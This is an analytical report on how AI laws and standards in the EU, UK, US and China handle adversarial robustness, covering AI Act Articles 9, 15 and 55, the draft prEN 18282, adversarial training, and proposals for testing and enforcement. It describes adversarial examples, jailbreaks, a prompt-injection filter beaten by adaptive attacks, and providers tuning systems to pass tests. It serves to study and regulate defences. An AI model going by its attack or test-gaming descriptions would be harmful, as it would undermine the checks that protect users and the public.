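None of the main AI laws and standards in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China appears to name an expected-outcome metric for performance under attack or to require adversarial training, so a developer who calculates expected viable performance, or the expected harm from misuse, does so by choice. China sets pass marks for chatbots' answers to prepared test questions, but not for their performance against an attacker who keeps looking for weaknesses. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act, the most detailed binding text, will require some systems to resist adversarial inputs, but it sets no figure for how well they must do so. The European standard that should supply the details is still a draft.

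### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it poses a significant risk of harm in an area listed in Annex III, such as education, employment or law enforcement.

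Many systems that researchers attack are outside Article 15. A mail sorter is not high-risk in either way, and the Act exempts financial fraud detection from its credit-scoring category. Cars come under vehicle-approval law instead. Article 15 will apply to a program that scores loan applicants, and to most tumour detectors, because they are medical devices.

An amendment of 8 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

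| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |

The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists delayed technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Article 15 is law, but no provider has to comply with it yet.

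### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Elsewhere the Act defines performance as the "ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". This resembles the idea of functionality behind expected viable performance (EVP), but the Act gives no way to measure performance.

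In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compare the Act's wording with machine learning research. They note that researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a score over time, and that low variance could count as consistent performance. Low variance alone would be a poor test, since a system that is 60% accurate every month has zero variance. Measuring variance would be more useful for identifying a malware scanner that performs well at release but misses far more malware once attackers find a way past it.

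Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with metrology and benchmarking authorities. It sets no deadline and does not oblige anyone to use the results. Still, an outcome-based metric could enter EU practice this way without a change in the law.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to declare the system's accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. It does not mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. Neither article prescribes a form for this information, so one provider might report robust accuracy at a stated perturbation size while another describes its tests in general terms.

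Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers can achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. They also have to limit feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs.

Nolte and colleagues conclude that "robustness" in this paragraph covers only unintended causes, such as noisy data or a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images. Adversarial robustness, as researchers call it, comes under "cybersecurity" in the next paragraph, so a European standard on "robustness" might not deal with adversarial inputs at all. The Act's preamble blurs the distinction by also using "technical robustness" for resistance to deliberate manipulation. Nolte and colleagues think this wording may be left over from 2019 ethics guidelines.

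Under paragraph 5, a system must be "resilient" when outsiders without authorisation exploit its weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including adversarial examples, tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality.

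The paragraph gives detection and response the same standing as prevention, and it does not name adversarial training, which is one way to prevent an attack. Robust accuracy measures neither detection nor response, and the response time that the AI Village proposed measures only response.

The list applies to "AI specific vulnerabilities", a term the Act leaves undefined. Nolte and colleagues propose that a vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with fixed rules written by a person. A sticker that makes a neural network misread a sign would probably meet this definition, but knocking the sign over would not, because no sign reader could then find it.

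### A threshold without an attack strength

Article 9, on risk management, contains the provision closest to a viability threshold. Providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. They must therefore choose the pass mark before they run the tests.

However, the provider chooses the metric, the threshold and the attack. Suppose the makers of models A and B, the two invented classifiers used to illustrate EVP, both commit to 70% accuracy under attack. If they test with perturbations of size 0.1, A scores 81% and B scores 87%, so both pass. At size 0.5, B still passes with 72%, but A fails with 25%. A pass mark for performance under attack means little without a threat model, which Article 9 does not require.

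### How much resilience is enough

The Act uses different words for the level of protection it requires:

| Provision | Subject | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "appropriate" |
| Article 15(4) | Errors and faults | "as resilient as possible" |
| Article 15(5) | Attacks | "resilient" |
| Article 55 | Security of the most capable general-purpose models | "adequate" |

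Nolte and colleagues read the first row as a general principle that the next two make more specific. On this reading, the Act is stricter about accidents than about attacks. They suggest this is because a provider has more control over faults in its own system than over what outsiders do. They also doubt that "adequate" differs in meaning from "appropriate", because the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both.

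The "appropriate" level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The provider must also balance the Act's requirements against one another and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Nolte and colleagues stress that the provider does not have to eliminate all risk, since nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to defences.

The Act requires a provider to take into account both a system's intended purpose and the state of the art. These can call for different levels of robustness, and the Act has no rule for combining them. The most robust image classifier in Bunzel's comparison kept about 75% accuracy under attack. If a task needs 95%, a provider could use the best model available and still have a system that is unfit for its purpose. The provider would then have to add other protection, such as a human check, or keep the system off the market.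 If a task needs only 60%, a model well below the state of the art could meet that need.

Providers can also show that they meet the cybersecurity requirements by obtaining a certificate under an older law, the EU Cybersecurity Act. The certificate counts only for the requirements it covers. Nolte and colleagues point out a mismatch, because the older law's definition of cybersecurity includes accidents as well as attacks.

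### What accuracy has to do with robustness

The AI Act does not define accuracy. Its annex on technical documentation treats accuracy as a sign of a system's capabilities and limits, and requires the provider to report it overall and for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. Nolte and colleagues take the word to mean good performance in general. On that reading, a provider could choose another metric that better suits the system's purpose, such as its cost savings or the harm done by its errors.

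The Act also leaves open what part accuracy should play in measuring robustness. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on unaltered and altered inputs and treat a smaller gap as a sign of greater robustness. The result depends heavily on the metric, and Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the metric that makes its system look best.

A tumour detector shows how easy this would be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show cancer. Without an attack, the detector finds 80 of the cancers and raises 100 false alarms. Under an attack that hides tumours, it finds 20 and still raises 100 false alarms.

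| Metric | No attack | Under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all scans | 98.8% | 98.2% | 0.6 points |
| Share of cancers found | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

A provider that reported only accuracy could truthfully call the attack almost harmless. Separate figures for each patient group would not reveal the problem either, unless they also separated people with cancer from people without it.

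Whichever metric the provider uses, measuring robustness by the gap can also make a useless model look more robust than a much more accurate one. A model that is 30% accurate without an attack and 28% accurate under attack loses only two points, while Model B loses 18 points at size 0.5 but is still 72% accurate. EVP avoids this error.

Nolte and colleagues want European standards and Commission guidelines to explain how providers should choose an accuracy measure, especially when providers also use it to assess robustness. The researchers leave specific metrics and thresholds to future work.

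### Systems in the law, models in the laboratory

Article 15 applies to AI systems, whereas most research on adversarial inputs tests models. A system contains one or more models and other parts, such as sensors, databases and the steps that process inputs and outputs. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider has to assess each component separately and then combine the results to assess the whole system. They base this on paragraph 5, which lists measures for several components, and on the reference to backups in paragraph 4.

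Combining the results is the difficult part, because the same component scores can produce different results for the whole system. Suppose a door opens only for people who pass both a face check and a voice check, and an attacker can fool each check 20% of the time. If the checks fail independently, the attacker gets in 4% of the time. If whatever fools one check also fools the other, the attacker gets in 20% of the time.

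The same problem arose in the stop-sign simulations by Wang and colleagues, where two attacks that fooled the detectors about equally often had very different effects on the car. Nolte and colleagues recognise that components affect one another, and suggest that providers formally describe how they evaluate the whole system. The driving results support the stronger conclusion that providers also have to attack the complete system and record what it does.

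### Adversarial testing under Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is already in force for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

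Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act's preamble lists the circumvention of safety measures among the threats, and Nolte and colleagues take this to cover jailbreaks.

Article 55 requires adversarial testing but sets no pass mark. A provider could report an attack success rate, the computation an attacker needs or the expected harm per year. The article does not require it to report how much useful work the model still does under attack.

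Other general-purpose models have no such duties. The Act also doesn't require any general-purpose model to withstand accidental problems such as noisy data. Nolte and colleagues think this omission may result from the late and complex negotiations over these models. But a general-purpose model can be part of a high-risk system. If a company's program for screening job applicants is built on a large language model, the program must meet Article 15 from December 2027, and the model may also have to meet Article 55.

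No harmonised standard supports Article 55. The Commission had not yet requested one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). It instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give the same legal benefit as a harmonised standard.

### How a European standard gets legal force

If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough. A precise standard could therefore turn "appropriate" into something close to a fixed requirement.

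The Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures they adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft was approved in its public consultation, known as the enquiry, it could skip the final vote, and comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version.

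This speeds up publication but makes errors harder to correct. If an expert pointed out during the enquiry that a draft had no usable pass mark for adversarial tests, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the first version without one.

Only one of the requested standards has been harmonised so far. It covers quality management (the procedures a provider uses to control its own work) and took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

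### The draft cybersecurity standard

The most important draft for adversarial inputs is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. CEN and CENELEC released it in May 2026 to support Article 15(5) (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to a warning on its cover, it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice.

The provider starts with the system's circumstances, then identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. The provider then chooses measures against each kind of attack, tests them and documents the results. For adversarial attacks, the measures fall under the five headings of Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The testing clause has separate parts for choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and stating what the attacker knows. These parts cover much of a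 threat model, which the Act itself does not require.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that results in significantly different and unwanted behaviour of the AI system. This is narrower than the Act's wording because it excludes entirely new inputs composed by an attacker, though the draft covers those through broader definitions of model evasion and prompt injection. The draft's definition is better for measuring outcomes because it refers to the behaviour of the system, while the Act refers to a mistake by the model. A sticker that hides a stop sign in a few camera images while the car still stops would be an adversarial example under the Act's wording but arguably not under the draft's.

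The draft's definition of risk combines the size of a loss with its probability, as severity-weighted metrics do. The Act is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and the draft's introduction mentions these too, but a note to the definition mentions only harm "to an organization". A lender that relied on the note alone could count its own losses from an attack and ignore those of the applicants it wrongly refused.

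The draft also settles two points that Nolte and colleagues had raised. It defines a "model flaw", which the Act does not explain, as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation that someone exploits. It also covers organisational measures, although Article 15(5) mentions only technical ones. A provider could hardly keep its response time short without organisational measures, such as having staff who handle reports of attacks.

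On the question of how much resilience is enough, the draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. It has one clause on required outcomes and another on acceptance criteria. Standards bodies sell the full text, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German catalogue entry, lists it from €149.80. The free opening pages contain no robustness metric, pass mark or mention of adversarial training.

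The contents list suggests that the paid pages do not fix many numbers either. The clause on acceptance criteria, the two clauses before it and the next chapter all begin on page 39. The clause can therefore be only a few paragraphs long, which is too short to set separate pass marks for medical devices, credit scoring and recruitment. More likely, the provider has to set its own criteria. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), includes a process for deciding which risks are acceptable.

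Even if the final standard recommends adversarial training, it will probably not require it in every case. One of the draft's principles allows a provider to use another measure when a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. A malware-scanner company that considers adversarial training counterproductive would have to argue either that this makes the technique not reasonably attainable or that the standard never required it.

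The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026 and ran until 15 July in Germany. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result. iTeh's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, slightly after the target of late 2026. The quality management standard took about three months from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, prEN 18282 could become harmonised in April 2027, eight months before the first high-risk systems have to comply.

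On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how EU standards for AI are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Standards for accuracy and robustness

The European Commission requested separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. The status of the accuracy and robustness specifications is less clear. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the major European drafts as of July 2026. One of them, prEN 18229, has parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, but no longer has the "Accuracy and robustness" part listed in an earlier edition. That work may continue under another number, since the sheet lists only major items. Some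 of it may also have moved to narrower drafts, such as one on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems.

Providers can already use ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to apply formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check, for example, whether a network's output stays stable across a defined range of inputs. Such a proof is the same kind of evidence as a certified radius. The series helps testers obtain and report these results, but it does not set the range a network must withstand. It is voluntary and gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

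The same is true of a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223* describes it as a cybersecurity baseline for AI systems, published in December 2025 to complement the Act. Developers must test a system's security before release, and operators must test it again before using it. The tests include deliberate manipulation, according to *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, a blog post by HackerOne, which sells security testing.

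### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

The ETSI standard grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but Britain remains a member of CEN, so its national standards body, BSI, will have to adopt prEN 18282 if CEN approves it. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) already lists the draft.

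British law sets a safety goal for a self-driving vehicle's overall behaviour rather than its detector's output. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. But the Act does not quantify this comparison or require a separate result for driving under attack.

In the United States, the main general guidance is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023). Organisations that follow it evaluate and document the security and resilience of their systems, but choose their own metrics and risk tolerance. NIST's guide to adversarial machine learning (2025) describes adversarial training as one possible defence and notes that it can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

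US industry regulators can impose binding rules, but they have not used this power to require a particular score for adversarial robustness. Makers of connected medical devices must submit a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities when they apply for approval. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance that also covers AI-specific threats, including model evasion. The road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. These reports measure real outcomes, but only after harm has occurred, and they may not show whether an attack caused the crash.

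China comes closest to a numerical requirement. A technical document of 2024, TC260-003, sets pass marks for generative AI services offered to the public:

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Answers to a sample of general safety questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | At most 5% refused |

A recommended national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. The last two rows prevent a service from passing by refusing everything, much as utility scores do in tests of AI agents. But testers draw the questions from a prepared collection, and a service that wrongly answers 15 of 300 forbidden questions passes, even though an attacker needs only one wording that works. The figures also count a mildly offensive answer and a dangerous one equally.

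Private certification comes closest to requiring adversarial training. HITRUST, a US organisation that began by certifying data security in health care, also certifies the security of AI systems. It requires applicants to evaluate whether they need additional measures such as adversarial training. A company with good reasons not to use the method can record them and still qualify. Certification is voluntary, and companies often seek it because customers ask for it.

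## Requiring adversarial training, a measured result, or both

A regulator that wants AI systems to withstand adversarial inputs could require companies to use adversarial training, reach or declare a measured result, or do both. Adversarial training is the obvious method to prescribe, because models trained this way have held up best in tests on images. However, it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, takes more computation and protects mainly against attacks similar to those used in training.

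### What adversarial training gains and costs

At a perturbation size of 8/255, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network gets almost every image wrong. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network got 45.8% right, and the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison gets 75.3% right. Over the same period, the accuracy lost on unaltered images fell from about eight percentage points to less than two.

Mądry and colleagues' method uses seven gradient calculations to attack each batch of images and one to adjust the weights, so training needs about eight times as much computing as usual. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite Mądry and colleagues for an increase of 100 to more than 1,000 times, but the method alone does not explain that figure. Larger networks, longer training and repeated trials would have to account for the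 rest. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at $40 to $100,000. At eight times that cost, a company that retrains every quarter would pay $320 to $800,000 each time.

A model that resists one kind of attack often does not resist others. Meyers (2025), in the Umeå University doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, finds that naive adversarial retraining tends to make models perform worse under different attacks. In retraining, the defender attacks a finished model, labels the altered inputs correctly, adds them to the training data and trains again. Mądry and colleagues instead renew the attack at every training step, so the finding applies mainly to versions of the method that need less computation. It still matters to regulators, because a company that only wants to comply will probably choose one of those versions.

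Meyers also argues that attackers need fewer resources than defenders. In tests on data for detecting intrusions and other anomalies, the time needed to find adversarial inputs grew linearly, while the time needed to train a model grew faster. Part of this gap arises because the thesis used kernel classifiers, which compare training examples in pairs, so doubling the data can quadruple the work. Neural networks do not have this problem, but Meyers found that attackers could spend only pennies to compromise networks that cost several dollars to train.

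The thesis turns this comparison into a metric, the **training rate and survival heuristic**, which divides attention between two quantities: the time needed to train a model and the average time an attacker needs to make it fail. If training takes an hour and each failure takes half a second, the attacker has a large advantage, and an engineer can reject the design early. However, the metric doesn't account for the harm each failure causes. A model that costs an attacker a penny to fool may still be safe to use if each error gains the attacker only a tenth of a penny.

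Meyers reports that cheap 8-bit graphics chips produced more robust networks than the usual 32-bit chips did. A tester would have to rule out gradient masking before relying on this result, since coarse rounding can stall an attack without making the network more robust.

For language models, the results from 2025 and 2026 are less encouraging. A trainer can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel, so finding a damaging message takes many trials. Most of the deterministic defences tested in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) failed against adapted attacks. In 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra safety training made a small model easier to break with a gradient-based attack. This is one comparison on one model, and safety training is broader than adversarial training, but a legislator still could not safely assume that more training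 of this kind always helps.

### A duty to train adversarially

A requirement to use adversarial training is easy to inspect, because an official can read the training records without setting a required accuracy or building a laboratory to attack the system. The requirement also offers some protection where testing is poor. Models trained on strong attacks have at least some real resistance, even if the tests are too weak to catch models that have none.

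Requiring adversarial training alone, however, can make systems less useful under attack. In the EVP experiments with a 70% viability threshold, training against moderate perturbations gave a higher score than training against larger ones. Model C in the table is the invented model B from the earlier EVP examples after training against larger perturbations.

| Perturbation size | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | EVP, threshold 70% |
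|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 90% | 82% | 72% | 58% | 45% | 0.43 |
| Model C | 85% | 77% | 69% | 64% | 60% | 0.36 |

An inspector who rewards stronger training would prefer C, even though the extra training reduced the model's EVP by about a sixth.

Fixing the training strength in law would not solve this, because the best strength depends on the task. For some tasks with very strict accuracy requirements, no adversarial training is best. If the law leaves the strength open, a company can comply by training on one-step attacks, which may give no resistance to PGD. The duty also makes companies spend money on the model when a second sensor or a human check might protect the system better.

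### A duty to reach or declare a result

A regulator could instead set a minimum result, such as 70% accuracy under attack up to perturbation size 0.5, and leave the method to the company. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, call this performance-based regulation. B would pass and C would fail, regardless of how they were trained. A company could also save money by using a human check instead of an expensive new model if both gave the same result.

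A milder version requires companies only to measure adversarial robustness and publish the result. This can be enough when the buyer bears most of the harm, as the owner of a mail sorter does. It is too weak for a car, because the pedestrians at risk did not choose the car and have no use for its published score.

The main danger of requiring a measured result is that companies will tune their systems to the test. Clark and Hadfield point to carmakers whose software detected emissions tests and changed the car's performance to pass them. (They name Volvo, but the article they cite is about Volkswagen.) An AI company can do something similar without meaning to cheat. Its engineers keep every change that raises the score, and some of those changes raise it only by hindering the particular attack used in the test. The resulting score can be misleading. The agent filter PIGuard, for example,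 stopped every fixed attack on one model but not the adaptive ones. Meyers likewise concludes that common robustness metrics poorly predict how models perform against attackers in general.

One remedy is to test with held-out attacks, which the company has never seen. Clark and Hadfield suggest that testers keep whole types of perturbation secret, not just individual altered inputs. Testers should still publish the threat model, including the largest permitted change, so the company knows what its system has to withstand.

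Keeping the attacks secret does not help much if a company can keep trying. Suppose the pass mark is 70%, the test uses 1,000 inputs, and a model's true accuracy under attack is 68%. The model has about a 9% chance of passing by luck. If the company submits ten equally good versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. Requiring a measured accuracy of 72.4%, which allows for sampling error at 95% confidence, cuts the chance to about 0.1% for one attempt and just over 1% for ten. The tester should also publish the number of attempts and change the secret attacks after each one, since even a "fail" with no details gives the company some information.

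### Both duties together

Requiring both adversarial training and a measured result guards against some failures of requiring either alone. The test would catch a model that had token or excessive training, and the training would give a model some resistance that does not depend on guessing the tester's attacks.

The two duties can also conflict. Suppose the law adopts the 99.99% accuracy that the AI Village considers necessary for malware scanners, and adversarial training lowers one scanner's accuracy below that level. The maker could then meet the accuracy requirement only by skipping the required training, so it would have no lawful product even if it could repair every bypass within hours.

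A more flexible rule would require the company to build an adversarially trained version (model B), test it alongside the ordinarily trained classifier (model A), and use whichever better serves the system's purpose. The company would choose B for a task that needs 70% accuracy under attack. If the task needed 92%, the company would reject B and either protect A by other means or not use it. This rule still makes every company pay for the extra training, which is hard to justify when attacks are rare and errors do little harm.

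### The case for other safeguards

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations need other safeguards more than they need robust models. They compare an ordinary model that fails under every attack with a robust one that is equally accurate with and without an attack. If attackers alter a share q of all inputs, the Software Engineering Institute's break-even rule, with a cost added for each kind of error, becomes

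$$q\,c_a\,(a-z) > (1-q)\,c_n\,z$$

where a is the ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and c_a and c_n are the costs of an error with and without an attack. If the two costs are equal, the condition becomes qa > z. (The paper's own general formula contains a slip, but this simpler condition follows from its assumptions.) If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers alter 1% of inputs, a robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate to be worth building.

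No robust image classifier is as accurate under attack as without one, so the real break-even share is higher. The table compares two robust CIFAR-10 networks with an ordinary one that is 95% accurate on unaltered images, assuming equal error costs:

| Robust network | Accuracy lost on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Break-even share, assumptions of Raff and colleagues | Break-even share, measured accuracy under attack |
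|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 7.7 points | 45.8% | 8.1% | 14.4% |
| Most robust in Bunzel's comparison, 2026 | 1.4 points | 75.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The case for robust image classifiers is therefore much stronger now than in 2017, at least for attacks of this kind and size.

Training costs make adversarial training even harder to justify. Suppose attackers alter 5% of inputs, the robust model loses two percentage points of accuracy, and every error costs $1. Under the assumptions of Raff and colleagues, the robust model saves 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.02 dollars, or about 2.8 cents, per prediction. If making it robust costs $100,000, the owner breaks even after about 3.6 million predictions.

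Raff and colleagues would rather reduce the number of attacks. A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone uses the model, add rules written by people, or retrain every quarter so that old attacks stop working. It can also check a random sample of predictions by hand. If reviewers check 300 predictions and find no attack, the company can be 95% confident that attackers alter fewer than 1% of inputs, provided the reviewers can recognise an attack.

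Raff and colleagues examine eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a Chinese government office's face check, then stole $77 million through false invoices. The researchers would have required people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key. They consider robust machine learning one of the few workable defences in only one case, an antivirus program that attackers could take apart at home. They would make it part of the solution in another case, where a face recognition company left its data and code exposed online.

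They do recommend robust models for governments, banks and successful suppliers of models to other companies. They also accept that attacking models will eventually become the easiest way to break in if companies improve only their ordinary security.

For a regulator, the main weakness in the argument is that it includes only the company's costs. Suppose a robust model loses five points of accuracy. If errors do the same harm with and without an attack, the model is worth using when attackers alter more than 5.3% of inputs. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm, that threshold falls to 0.06%, or about one input in 1,800. The same system could have the higher threshold for the company and the lower one for the public.

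The argument also relies on attacks being difficult. Raff and colleagues cite work in which attackers with partial knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. The tests on commercial cars, where attacks worked in only two of 30 combinations, also suggest that attacks are difficult. But Marcus Comiter had warned in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) against relying on technical difficulty. Comiter compared attacks to deepfakes, which took advanced methods to invent but spread widely once someone put the methods into a simple app. The eight cases also don't include a language-model agent, which an attacker can try to mislead with ordinary sentences.

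The safeguards also need testing. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to estimate how likely each kind of attack was, and they did not measure how well their proposed safeguards would have worked in the eight cases. Requiring a measured result from the whole system would show, case by case, whether the safeguards are enough. A company could pass without a robust model if its key checks and audits kept attackers out, but it would have to do more if its safeguards failed.

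### Proposals for enforcement

Comiter's Belfer Center report proposes compliance programmes modelled on the security rules for card payments. Before using an AI system, an organisation would ask what value it adds, how easy it is to attack, how much damage an attack could do, what the organisation would lose by not using the system, and whether there are alternatives. The answers would determine how far to rely on AI, from full autonomy to none. The organisation would also protect its data and models, watch for signs of an attack and prepare a response plan.

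Comiter applies the questions to a social network's filter for extremist posts. The filter is easy to attack, but nothing else can handle the volume, and a defeated filter leaves the network no worse off than having no filter. Comiter would therefore allow it, with regular checks by people. (A network that had dismissed its moderators because it had a filter would be worse off.)

Comiter would make compliance compulsory for government systems, companies that sell AI to the government, and private uses where an attack could severely harm society. Regulators could be more lenient after an attack if the company had made a good-faith effort. This suits a field where nobody can prevent every attack, but it rewards effort more than results, because a company could answer every question carefully and still release a system that fails. Comiter also wants critical data and models kept secret, which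 makes outside testing harder. Instead of publishing them, Comiter suggests giving a trusted auditor access.

Clark and Hadfield propose a market of licensed private regulators. The government would set the required outcomes, and every company in the field would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency, and would lose their licences if the companies they oversee missed the government's targets. Officials would then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

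Their worked example is robustness testing for commercial drones. A private regulator might test each drone's model against secret attacks before release, help the maker with adversarial training, and use mathematical proof to check that small changes to the input cannot alter the output. The regulator would have a reason to find cheaper methods that reduce accuracy less, because drone makers could switch to a competing regulator.

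One licensing measure Clark and Hadfield suggest, the frequency of successful attacks during deployment, is close to what the public cares about but hard to interpret. If one company reports two successful attacks in 100,000 flights and another reports ten, the first may have safer drones, face fewer attackers or be worse at noticing attacks. The government would also need controlled attacks, which they propose for auditing the private regulators.

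The bigger risk is that private regulators will please the companies that pay them. Clark and Hadfield write that credit rating agencies, paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated, gave high ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. Officials could not credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval because so many financial rules relied on the ratings. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work before two 737 MAX planes crashed. A 2015 inquiry had already found that one government inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people at manufacturers, had reviewed the work of only nine in a year.

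A more promising precedent is an international programme in which private auditors inspect makers of medical devices and governments audit the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This shows that companies will use such a scheme, though Clark and Hadfield say it is too early to judge how well it works. The drone scheme is only a proposal.

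Procurement is a simpler place to start, because a public buyer usually knows what the system is for and the consequences of its errors. The buyer can write a minimum result into the contract and keep the right to retest. It should set that minimum separately for each purchase, since 70% accuracy under attack may be more than one job needs but too low for another. Certification has the same problem on a larger scale. A certificate that B is "robust" would mislead a buyer who needs 92% accuracy, so the certificate should state the purpose, the threshold and the attacks.

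### Who sets the threshold

Even without an attacker, choosing an acceptable level of accuracy involves value judgements. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices behind the "appropriate" accuracy that the EU AI Act requires, and illustrates them with software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer.

The developer first chooses a metric. One app claimed 99.8% accuracy, but accuracy means little for a disease as rare as melanoma. The developer then decides how to balance several metrics. The F1 score combines precision and recall, but a detector with 90% recall and 20% precision has the same F1 score (33%) as one with 20% recall and 90% precision, which misses eight times as many cancers.

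Choosing the test data is another value judgement, because a test with few dark-skinned patients provides little evidence of how well the software will work for them. The developer also sets the pass mark. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should outperform dermatologists, while software that only supports a family doctor might be acceptable at a lower level. Robustness also requires choosing how strong an attack the system must withstand.

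Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect European standards to prescribe a procedure and leave these choices to the provider, and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the Act. The provider knows the system best but gains from a low pass mark. A regulator does not gain from one but may know little about the costs of a particular hospital or delivery company.

Who sets each threshold should depend on who bears the harm. The system's owner can set the threshold for usefulness, because the owner loses money if the system works badly. A public authority should set the threshold for harm to other people, and should also decide which attacks count for each threshold. The provider would document the reasons for each metric and report the results separately, so that a good score on one cannot hide a bad score on another.

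### How much testing to require

Every additional attack, perturbation size and retest costs money. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises work on this problem by Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, staff at the EU AI Office and the Commission's research centre who wrote in a personal capacity. They turn the EU's legal principle of proportionality into three criteria for evaluating the most advanced general-purpose models. A test must provide enough information about a specific risk (suitability). There must be no less burdensome test that would provide comparable information (necessity). The information must also be worth the burden (balancing).

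The same criteria are useful for narrower systems. A test with only fixed attacks would fail on suitability if real attackers adapt to the defence. A rule requiring many evenly spaced measurements along a performance curve could fail on necessity, because the method of Arcaini and colleagues can give nearly the same score with far fewer. Balancing is harder because it has no formula. A $200,000 test would be excessive for a mail sorter that saves $50,000 a year, but cheap for an agent that controls a city's payments.

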